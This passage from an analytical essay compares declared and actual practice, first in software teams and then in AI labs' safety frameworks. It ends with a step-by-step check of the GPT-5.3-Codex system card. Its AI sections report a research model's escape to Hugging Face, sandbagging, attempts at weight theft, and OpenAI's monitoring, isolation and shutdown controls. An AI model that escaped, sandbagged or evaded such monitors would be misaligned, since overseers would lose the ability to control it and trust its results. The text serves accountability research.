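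The query can also pass changes that the reviewer hasn't read. Change 7 passed, but if it is 900 lines long and Chris opened the pull request two minutes before it was merged, Ana can't have read it. Matthies and colleagues have a separate rule for such cases, which lists pull requests closed quickly and without comments.

In their course paper, Matthies and colleagues call a detected violation a false positive if it poses no real problem for the team. By that definition, Ana's midnight repair would not count as a violation. This makes sense for a team that wants to improve, but an outsider checking whether the team kept its promise should count the repair and judge the harm separately. Otherwise the number of deviations depends on what the team considers a problem.

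### Written guidelines and GitHub's logs

*Do as I Do, Not as I Say*, by Elazhary, Storey and colleagues, compares the written contribution guidelines of GitHub projects with their activity logs. The researchers read the guidelines of 72 busy projects and collected four weeks of logs for the 53 whose logs they could get. They conclude that about 68% of the projects diverge significantly from their own guidelines, but that figure appears to be the share of projects that told contributors to use pull requests. In 52 of the 53 projects, they found commits made directly to the main branch with no linked pull request, and on average 93% of commits were of this kind.

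The 93% is probably too high. Elazhary and colleagues matched commits with pull requests using references that developers wrote, but they report that developers rarely wrote them, even though the guidelines of 14 projects called for them. A commit that went through a pull request could therefore look like a direct commit if its author forgot the reference.

The rule may also not apply to everyone. Projects write contribution guidelines largely for newcomers, and the core developers may have agreed among themselves that they can commit directly. Elazhary and colleagues lean towards this reading, since they fault the guidelines for leaving out accepted ways of contributing. If they are right, many of these projects followed an orderly process that their guidelines described incompletely.

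### Continuous Integration Theater

Continuous integration means merging everyone's work into the main branch at least daily, and building and testing the result automatically. A team can easily install a service for the automatic part, but it still has to merge often, write tests and repair failed builds itself. Some practitioners call it "continuous integration theater" when a team has the tool without the habits. Felidré, Furtado and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration Theater*, measured how common this is in 1,270 open-source projects that used Travis CI, a popular service. Their data cover 534,417 builds from February 2012 to March 2016.

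| Symptom | Cut-off | Where the cut-off comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrequent commits | Fewer than 2.36 per weekday | Average of the sample | 60% of projects |
| Builds left broken | At least one for more than four days | Upper quartile of the sample | 85% of projects |
| Slow builds | At least one over ten minutes | Practitioners' rule of thumb | 16% of 261 projects |
| Few tests | None | | Tests covered 79% of the code on average in 51 projects, and 4% in the lowest |

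The two alarming results depend on cut-offs that Felidré and colleagues took from their own sample. They acknowledge this and explain that no accepted standard exists, but the problem is serious. If every project had committed twice as often, the average would have doubled and the same 60% would still have fallen below it. When a few very busy projects pull up an average, most projects will be below it however diligent they are.

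The cut-off also doesn't account for team size. The guidance that Felidré and colleagues cite calls for developers to integrate their work at least daily. A lone programmer can do that with one commit a day, while a team of twenty would need about twenty commits a day. The researchers grouped projects by lines of code rather than number of developers, so they can't tell which projects met the guidance.

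The figure for broken builds has a similar weakness. Four days is the upper quartile, so roughly a quarter of broken builds stayed broken for longer. Suppose that all teams were equally prompt and that chance alone decided which breakages dragged on. A project that broke its build *k* times would then have at least one long breakage with probability

1 − 0.75^*k*

which is 87% for *k* = 7. The projects averaged about 420 builds each, so seven breakages is not many. A result near 85% is what one would expect even if every team repaired three quarters of its broken builds within four days.

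Felidré and colleagues took only their cut-off for slow builds from outside the sample, and by that measure they found little theater. They had build times for just 261 projects, nearly all in Java. A fast build is also weak evidence of good practice, because a project with hardly any tests builds quickly too.

Even an automatic record depends on how people set it up. Test coverage in ConnectBot, the project with the lowest coverage, jumped from 4% to 29% after a single commit. Felidré and colleagues found that the commit's author had excluded some directories from the build.

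The word "theater" suggests that these teams were pretending, but the researchers had no statements from the teams to compare with the logs, so they treated an installed tool as a declaration. Some teams may have installed Travis CI only to test contributions from strangers, and never have meant to merge daily. Even a team that says it practises continuous integration has not promised anything very definite. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (Soares, Sizilio and colleagues, 2021), a review of 101 studies, reports that the term has no agreed definition. It describes an earlier review that sorted statements about the practice into 22 groups and found disagreement in 16. Felidré and colleagues therefore have good evidence of what the projects did, but much weaker evidence that it contradicted anything the projects had said.

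### Developers who thought they tested half the time

*When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2015) uses both survey answers and activity logs from the same people. In the study, 416 developers installed WatchDog, an extension for the Eclipse programming environment. When they registered, they could answer a short survey on how they tested and how much of their time they spent on it. WatchDog then recorded when they read, edited or ran tests, across a total of 24,255 hours of work.

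The developers estimated that they spent 48% of their time on tests, but WatchDog measured 25%. The average gap was smaller, at 14 percentage points, when the researchers compared each project's estimate with its own measurement. Claims about method were less well supported. Developers said they used test-driven development in 93 projects, and the researchers could confirm it, to some degree, in 12.

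Beller and colleagues searched the logs for a pattern based on the textbook definition of test-driven development. In this pattern, the developer runs a test that passes, changes the test so that it fails, and then edits the program until the test passes again. They found that nobody can follow this strictly all the time, because a test for a component that does not exist yet will not run. They therefore added a lenient version, which allows developers to skip some test runs and to mix the two kinds of editing. Of 416 developers, 10 matched the strict pattern at least once and 33 the lenient one, so the practice was rare under either definition.

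Some of the gap in testing time may come from different ideas of what testing is. WatchDog's logs are also incomplete, because they cover only time spent reading and editing test code in Eclipse. A developer who tries out the program by hand, or sends changes to a server that runs the tests, does more testing than WatchDog could record. Beller and colleagues mention that some of Eclipse's own developers leave tests to a server because running them locally would make their machines unusable. In 57% of projects WatchDog recorded no work on tests in the editor, which doesn't rule out testing elsewhere.

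Other biases probably made the measured share too high. The researchers had advertised WatchDog to people interested in testing, the developers knew it was recording them, and WatchDog counted any Java file with "test" in its name or folder as a test. Beller, Gousios and colleagues monitored 2,443 developers over two and a half years for a larger follow-up, *Developer Testing in the IDE* (2019), which covered four programming environments and two languages. Developers again believed they spent half their time testing but actually spent about a quarter.

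These developers had little apparent reason to lie. They were filling in a survey for a free tool that they had chosen to install, and the tool would show them their real figures. Their average estimate is very close to a rule of thumb, published by Fred Brooks in 1975, that testing takes half of development time. Many may have given the figure that programmers consider normal, but this is only my best guess, and it would be wrong to assume it of any one developer.

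People can report their practice more accurately than this. After the Hannover course, the students answered an anonymous questionnaire about how often they had written the test first. Eight answered "sometimes", four "most of the time", two "never" and none "always", which fits the 49% in the logs fairly well. They had just finished a five-day project, they had only four answers to choose from, and the teachers had discussed the violations with them halfway through. With 14 students this is only weak evidence, but it seems plausible that people are better at describing recent work they have had feedback on than at estimating their habits.

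A false statement about a process is therefore poor evidence of dishonesty. Someone who writes in a system card that staff reviewed all test results may sincerely believe it, even if it is false, because colleagues who also believe it told them so. The strongest evidence of a gap between declared and actual practice comes from records that computers made during the work, and AI labs mostly keep these records internal.

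### Scrum in game studios

*Is Agile Not Agile Enough?*, by McKenzie, Morales-Trujillo and colleagues, found a gap between declared and actual practice using interviews rather than logs. The researchers interviewed one senior developer at each of eight game studios in New Zealand, asking first which method the studio used and then about each element of that method. Only two of the eight studios used all of Scrum. Many had no agreed definition of when a task is finished, and several never held retrospectives, the meetings in which a team discusses how to work better. An earlier study by McKenzie and colleagues found that all 12 studios it examined overestimated how closely they followed their methods.

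In the interviews, the same person made the general claim and, when asked a more specific question, gave details that contradicted it. Postmortem authors rarely face such questions, so when the producer of *Reckoning* writes that his studio ran "pure Scrum", the statement is best read as a description of what the studio intended. The same caution applies to the labels that Politowski and colleagues gave their 20 games.

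Some studios departed from Scrum because they misunderstood it. One rejected cross-functional teams, arguing that no single person can do every job in game development. Scrum requires only that the team as a whole has the necessary skills.

### When a deviation does no harm

Other studios had good reasons for not applying Scrum strictly throughout. A game's artwork passes through a predictable series of stages, from concept to model to texture, and planning it in sprints adds work for little benefit. Studios therefore often used Scrum for the game's features and Kanban for its art, since Kanban lets tasks move continuously from one stage to the next. Many also applied Scrum loosely at the start of a project, while they were still finding out whether the game was fun, and more strictly as it took shape.

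A deviation is harmless if the reason for the step does not apply. Felidré and colleagues found that projects with fewer than 1,000 lines of code left a broken build unrepaired for about 20 days on average, compared with one or two days in large projects. A broken build stops other people from working, but a small project may have only one developer and hardly any users. A deviation can even be an improvement if the team achieves the step's purpose in a better way, as the studios did with their artwork.

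A team is not always a good judge of this. In McKenzie and colleagues' interviews, the studios that had moved furthest from Scrum complained that the textbook version was "simply not agile enough", and also reported problems with communication or leadership. The researchers suspect that the missing practices contributed to these problems. They may be right, but eight interviews aren't enough to establish it, and the studios that followed Scrum most closely also had trouble with knowledge silos and commitment. Zazworka and colleagues found no link between following the process and product quality, but they studied only two student teams for one week, so they were unlikely to detect one.

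Outsiders can at least insist on knowing when a rule changed. The Hannover cycle lets a manager rewrite the process to match what people do. This is sometimes the right decision, but it means that what they do no longer counts as a violation. Zazworka and colleagues recommend storing every version of a rule so that later projects can learn from it. If the versions are dated, an outsider can also see whether the team changed the rule before or after departing from it.

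## What AI labs say they will do before and after a release

A release is hard to check against a safety framework because frameworks mix promises with explanations, definitions and hopes. A reader first has to turn each promise into something they can look for, as the analysts in Hannover did with test-driven development. For each step, the reader needs to know what triggers it, who acts, what they do, what work product they leave behind and by when, and how much the company has left to its own judgement.

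AI labs make broadly similar promises, though the details differ by company. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the labs' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include plans to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before safeguards are ready, tests designed not to underestimate the model, a timetable for those tests, internal and external oversight, and regular updates to the policy. OpenAI is a useful example because its promises appear in several documents, some of them written to meet legal requirements, and because it has already had to apply the most demanding promise.

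### What triggers a safeguard at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company was still applying when it released Astra in September 2026, tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI designed it for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

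A model that reaches High in any of the three abilities needs security controls. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get the model. Cybersecurity requires those safeguards, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. AI self-improvement requires only security controls at High, although OpenAI defines that level as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

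If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three tracked categories, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The framework also covers five abilities that OpenAI is still studying and lists a "potential response" to each. One of these abilities is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. In response, OpenAI would either find a testing method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. The word "potential" suggests that these responses are not declared steps, but OpenAI phrases most of them as instructions, so a critic could reasonably read them as promises.

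Other statements are clearly aspirations rather than promises. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI called safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) an "aspirational north star". No release can violate an aspiration, so such statements do not belong on a checklist.

### Steps added after the July escape

Most of the steps in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are tied to a model's release. The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI has since declared steps that apply during training.

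The first set appeared in August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored staff use of its best models and major reinforcement learning runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model at the time.

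The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (word fragment) it writes. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than updating it).

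OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as 30 minutes from the activity itself. Under OpenAI's wording, if the system took a day to notice a theft and staff received the alert 20 minutes later, OpenAI would have met its target.

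The second set is in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes its three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access, inside three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It monitors all inference. If a model reaches the internet, the system pages security staff and stops the job automatically.
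2. **Internal deployment.** Staff use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour. Some of the tests replay records of earlier programming work to see how the new model would act. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have.
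3. **External deployment.** OpenAI runs further tests, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also goes back over the alerts from internal use. After release, it looks for misuse across many accounts, which filters on a single conversation could miss.

OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring in the research stage because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Research models have not finished safety training, and they sometimes work in larger groups than any customer would use. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

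A system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The declared limits also allow up to 30 minutes for an alert and 30 minutes for staff to examine it, so stopping a job could take about an hour, plus however long the monitors take to detect a problem, which has no limit. In September, before it announced Control Room, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a job that had found a way onto the internet.

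### What the law requires

California's SB 53 also requires a large developer's framework to cover the internal use of its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. For example, if a lab starts a required test three weeks late, that could be one violation, one for each day, or none if the framework gave no date.

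The law bans misleading statements about compliance but exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception probably protects sincere mistakes about whether a test took place. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and the office receives more than the public does. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document it published in May 2026, is in Europe a public summary of a fuller framework.

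In California, the same document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and adds the manipulation of public opinion to the list of risks. But its commitments are weaker. Its top tier for cyberattacks is defined almost the same way as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, but OpenAI does not promise to halt development at that tier. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI promises only not to deploy it until safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently.

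If only the compliance document is binding in California, OpenAI could break its promise to halt development without breaking the law. A prosecutor might answer that OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. OpenAI also called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it announced the newer document. But it said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, and a regulator can't enforce the promises a lab places in that voluntary category.

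### Ten steps, and who can check them

The table below lists ten of OpenAI's declared steps. The first two come from the Preparedness Framework, the next five from the Frontier Governance Framework, the eighth from the August post and the last two from *Managing frontier AI risk*.

| | Trigger | Who does what | Work product | Deadline | Left to judgement | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
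| 1 | A model reaches High in cybersecurity | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, approves safeguards against misalignment | Safeguards Report | Before large-scale internal use | What counts as large-scale | Partly, from a summary |
| 2 | A model reaches Critical | OpenAI halts further development | A standard for Critical safeguards | Until it has specified the standard | What counts as development | Partly, from announcements |
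| 3 | A covered model launches | OpenAI publishes details of its risk assessment | System card or other report | At launch | Which details to publish | Yes |
| 4 | Remaining risk is too high | OpenAI withholds the model or adds safeguards | Written justification for accepting the risk | Before deployment | What level is acceptable | No |
| 5 | Six months pass | OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models | Updated report, if needed | Every six months | Whether an exception applies | No |
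| 6 | OpenAI makes a material change to the compliance document | OpenAI publishes the change and its reasons | Changelog | Within 30 days | What counts as material | Yes |
| 7 | A year passes | OpenAI assesses whether the document is still adequate | Framework Assessment | At least every 12 months | Which factors to consider | No |
| 8 | Monitors report a likely breach of a critical boundary | Three teams pause the activity unless they can show a false alarm | Logs of the alert and the pause | 30 minutes | What counts as conclusive | No |
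| 9 | One of the most capable models is due for release | Outside testers examine it | Test results | Before release | Which models qualify | Partly, if the testers confirm it |
| 10 | A safeguard fails, with or without harm | OpenAI investigates and discloses the failure | Public report | None | Whether disclosure is possible and appropriate | Partly, for failures it discloses |

Outsiders can check only two of the ten steps without help from OpenAI or its testers: whether it published a report at launch and whether it published a changelog. Even for the changelog, someone has to keep old copies of the document to notice a change that OpenAI did not announce. The steps that make a model safer are all among the other eight.

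Outsiders cannot always check whether OpenAI carried out its six-monthly review, even though the review has a firm date. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code of Practice. If no update appears after six months, an outsider cannot tell whether staff met and applied an exception or forgot the date, so the step is unreported.

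Few of the ten steps name anyone more specific than OpenAI. The rule on alerts is the most specific, since it names three teams and states what they must do and how long they have. But the process is entirely internal, so outsiders can't check whether the rule is followed unless OpenAI publishes the times of its alerts and shutdowns.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. OpenAI could publish the dates when the Safety Advisory Group received a Safeguards Report and when large-scale internal use began, without revealing anything about the safeguards. Those two dates would show whether staff had finished the report in time. Readers would still have to trust the dates, but publishing a false date is much riskier than publishing a vague paragraph.

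OpenAI's documents also differ in how firmly they commit the company to outside testing. In the compliance document, OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent testers. The November document includes outside testing of the most capable models in the release process. If OpenAI skipped this testing, it would depart from the process in the November document but not from the one in the compliance document.

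### What it means to halt development

Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied its rule for the Critical level. On the evening of 6 August 2026, staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity, and OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI writes in its compliance document that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Under that approach, its promise to halt development applied to Astra once staff reached their conclusion.

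OpenAI paused the Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements and continued other work. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation met the requirements, while a significant number of jobs were still waiting. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. It confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical and released it two days later.

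Whether this was a halt depends on how one reads the clause. Under a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all training of Astra until it had a finished standard for Critical safeguards. Under a looser one, it only had to stop the work for which it had not yet specified adequate controls, which is roughly what it did. The clause supports the looser reading to some extent, because it requires OpenAI to have *specified* the safeguards. But a company could do that very quickly, so this reading makes the promise rather weak, and many readers of the framework in 2025 probably expected more from the word "halt".

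In its August and September posts, OpenAI describes the controls it added, such as isolated test environments, encrypted checkpoints and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, but it does not set out a Critical standard with pass marks that an outsider could compare with those controls. Instead, it says it believes Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the framework's general test for any release.

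The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also doesn't establish that OpenAI was carrying out this clause, though a reader can be fairly sure that a pause happened. In August, OpenAI attributed the pause to both the Hugging Face incident and the findings about Astra. In September, it described the pause as following the incident.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI measured how much the frameworks commit companies to. They scored 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can see where they disagree.

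The scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues then calculated what an imaginary company would score if it adopted the best practice of any company on every criterion. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the score of company *j* on criterion *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the criterion's share of the total weight, this "peer ceiling" is

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

and came to 54%, three times the median.

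| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: which safeguards the company will use | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: which risks it looks for | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis: how much risk it accepts, and how it measures it | 39% | 17% |

The large gap in governance is the most useful result here because companies could close it without a scientific breakthrough, for example by appointing an executive responsible for risk, as other industries do. The median score for having such an executive was 0%, and only Anthropic described the role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who normally check whether staff follow company procedures. Without these auditors, a lab may not know which of its declared steps it has missed.

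The ceiling is a slightly generous measure of what is feasible. If two companies each scored full marks on a different half of the criteria, each would have 50% and the ceiling would be 100%, although neither would have shown that one company can do everything. Scoring also involves judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and taking the highest of twelve scores favours those where the judge was lenient. Still, most of the governance practices do not conflict. A company with a risk executive, for example, could presumably also have an auditor.

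Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Anthropic's first place is therefore weak evidence about its conduct. Conformance checking also puts companies with detailed frameworks at a disadvantage, because it is easier to find violations of a specific commitment than of a promise to act "as appropriate". The loose rule on refactoring in the Hannover course was hard to check for the same reason.

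The frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" at the points that matter most, such as a decision to pause development. Stelling and colleagues allow that this may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain, but conclude that the frameworks currently work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account. That seems right, and it is awkward for legislators, who have built their laws around these documents.

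### Why the version matters

Companies also rewrite their frameworks. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as one category. In the second, published in April 2025, it still tracked AI self-improvement but moved two other parts of that category to a list of abilities under study: a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, and its ability to survive or copy itself without help. OpenAI said it did not yet understand these risks well enough to measure them. In practice, the two abilities now have a set of potential responses instead of a category with thresholds.

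AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reviewed the second version and called it clearly better than the first but "underspecified and totally inadequate". The review welcomed the added attention to misalignment risks when staff use a model internally, which the first version had covered in one sentence. Its main criticism was that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework was not much of a commitment. A new version can therefore add a step while outsiders still cannot tell whether the company has performed it.

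In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic argued that a lab that stops alone leaves the lead to less careful competitors and may make the world less safe. The argument has some merit, since one lab's pause does not slow the others. But every lab can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could lower their standards together. Their 34% score for Anthropic predates version 3.0, so it does not apply to the current policy.

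Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate, less detailed document for complying with California's law. Anthropic can therefore change its main policy without necessarily changing the document that the state enforces.

Labs often have good reasons to change a framework. A lab that finds a better test should not have to keep running the old one, and OpenAI's new monitoring rules are stricter than those they replaced. But without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change strengthens or weakens the framework. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. OpenAI's promise to publish a changelog for its compliance document within 30 days partly addresses this problem, but 30 days is long enough for a lab to change a rule, release a model under the new one and explain the change afterwards.

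A fair check compares a lab's decision with the version of its policy in force at the time. For GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, that is the second version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published its compliance document in May and declared its 30-minute rule for alerts in August, so the release can't be judged by either.

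## What a system card records, with one release checked step by step

A reader who wants to check the release of GPT-5.3-Codex has two main documents, a safety framework from April 2025 and a system card from 5 February 2026. Parts of the framework read like a list of steps, but labs write system cards mainly to describe the model, so information about what staff did and when is scattered among the card's test descriptions, caveats and corrections. The reader has to collect that information before comparing the two documents.

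### Where a card contains evidence of process

Dates are probably the most useful evidence, and cards contain few of them. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking skills. The model's *System Card* (2026) says an early version became available for internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the card came out. OpenAI gives the months in which red-teamers tested a safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex, and says it began monitoring internal use "five months ago", so around September 2025. It gives no date for the decision to release the model.

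Labs also report hours of testing, but these measure only effort. OpenAI noticed anecdotally that skilled red-teaming groups found universal jailbreaks in less time, while less skilled groups spent longer and found none. A lab could therefore report more hours because its testers were less skilled.

Anthropic says every test in the Mythos Preview card used the final version of the model, with its safeguards, unless the card notes an exception. One exception is the work with human experts on biological and chemical weapons, for which Anthropic explains that it used an earlier version because the work takes so long. It also reports that the two versions had comparable abilities on automated tests, which is about as much as a reader can ask for. According to OpenAI's card, two outside testers worked on a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-5.3-Codex, but readers have to trust that it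 was representative.

Labs name their outside testers but usually summarise the findings themselves. The day after Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card, it corrected its summary of Eleos AI Research's assessment of the model's welfare because the summary did not reflect the latest version of Eleos's report. Naming the testers is useful partly because they can then read the card and object.

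Cards identify approvers by office rather than by name. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how a new model changes the company's risk assessment after specialists write up their findings and colleagues comment. OpenAI's card refers to the Safety Advisory Group.

Admissions deserve more weight than most statements in a system card, because a lab gains little by inventing them. Anthropic admits that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too heavily on monitoring the model's written reasoning.

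Some cards have a changelog. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed how one safeguard worked and rewritten the descriptions of it throughout the card. The changelog lists the affected sections and mentions a deleted footnote, but does not reproduce the old text. A reader who opened the card in July would mostly have found descriptions of the revised safeguard, and would have needed an older copy to learn what was in place at release.

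The GPT-5.3-Codex card has no changelog, and some of its text is evidently older than the model. In the paragraph on security controls, OpenAI describes protecting the model weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from July 2025. Reused text is poor evidence that staff reviewed security for this release, though it may still be true.

### Steps that appear only in the card

Anthropic used to give its staff access to a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities worried the company, so it added a step. For 24 hours, it gave access only to a small testing group and kept the model out of internal tools such as Claude Code, in which a model can run commands by itself.

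A team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real requests from colleagues to see how the new model would handle them. In another, security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights or cryptographic keys. The team found no sign of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

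Anthropic writes that the testers in its review did not push the model hard enough in long working sessions, which worried them most, and that the short window encouraged them to look for blatant failures. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, when staff were using the model. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and says it will repeat it for future models.

A checklist drawn from a safety framework would miss this review. Conformance checking also has to list steps beyond the declared process, which usually count in a lab's favour. Anthropic promised to repeat the review, so it is now part of the declared process, even though the promise is in a system card. OpenAI similarly promised in the GPT-5.3-Codex card to fix the six universal jailbreaks its red-teamers had found. A check of either company's next card should include these promises.

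### A coding scheme for cards

A single system card rarely shows whether or how a lab carried out a step, so it helps to code the evidence rather than the outcome. The codes "performed differently" and "unreported" still work, and three more specific codes replace "performed" and "not performed".

- Shown with a work product. The card includes a result, such as a score or a named tester's findings, that somebody could in principle contest.
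- Asserted only. The lab writes that it performed the step but provides nothing to check.
- Stated as not done. The lab writes that it did not perform the step, or that what it did falls short.

A step counts as performed whether the lab shows it or only asserts it, but the reader relies much more on the lab's word for an asserted step. Even a published result is weaker evidence than a log, because the lab chose what to publish.

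If the lab and its critics disagree about whether the framework required a step, the coder should record the dispute separately and still code the evidence. Coders should not fill gaps by assuming the lab did what labs normally do, for the same reason that Gunawi and colleagues refused to guess at the causes of outages. Ideally, two people would code each card independently and publish how often they agreed.

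### GPT-5.3-Codex against OpenAI's framework

On launch day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI is more cautious in the system card, where it says it treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. It tested hacking ability with three benchmarks covering professional hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications and attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for High.

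The table compares the card with 17 steps from the second version of the Preparedness Framework.

| Declared step | What the card contains | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Test abilities in every tracked category | Results for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Shown |
| Run those tests on a version that almost never refuses | A refusal rate of 8.3% on one biology test | Performed differently |
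| Send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group | Only a mention of the group's reviews of earlier models | Unreported |
| Develop a threat model | A general description | Asserted only |
| Get the group's approval for the threat model | Nothing | Unreported |
| Set a pass mark for each safeguard | One pass mark, for a filter that recognises cybersecurity topics | Unreported for the rest |
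| Measure how well the safeguards work | 3,526 hours of red-teaming on earlier checkpoints, among other tests | Performed differently |
| Write a Safeguards Report on misuse | A public summary with test results and remaining risks | Shown, in summary |
| Get the group's judgement on those safeguards | A sentence reporting that it found them sufficient | Asserted only |
| Leave the final decision to OpenAI's leadership | Nothing | Unreported |
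| Have security controls that meet the High standard | A paragraph that names an older product | Asserted only |
| Arrange outside tests of abilities, if warranted | Results from the security company Irregular and a US government centre | Shown |
| Arrange outside tests of safeguards, if warranted | Results from a UK government institute | Shown |
| Have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Monitoring that OpenAI considers inadequate for a Safeguards Report | Stated as not done, for monitoring; wording disputed |
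| Write a Safeguards Report on misalignment | Nothing | Unreported; wording disputed |
| Respond to any sandbagging | Evidence of sandbagging, but no response | Unreported |
| Publish the tests, the results and the reasons for release | The card itself | Shown |

The card shows five of the framework's steps and only asserts three others. Two more were performed differently, six are unreported, and one is stated as not done. These totals depend on how finely the framework is divided into steps, so the pattern is more informative. The card records tests well but decisions poorly, since most of the steps it shows are tests and four of the six unreported steps are approvals or internal reports.

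Some of the unreported steps surely took place. Someone in charge must have approved the release, and OpenAI probably thought this too obvious to mention, much as game developers rarely write about ordinary testing. It is less certain that the Safety Advisory Group approved the threat model, because a team could build safeguards without that approval.

The public version of the threat model covers long campaigns by capable attackers, such as espionage or large-scale financial disruption, but not everyday crime such as phishing. OpenAI used the model to sort requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions, and the safeguards block requests based on these categories. This is indirect evidence that staff did the threat modeling. But the card describes no specific route to severe harm that an outsider could challenge, so the step counts as asserted only.

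### What the red-teaming hours bought

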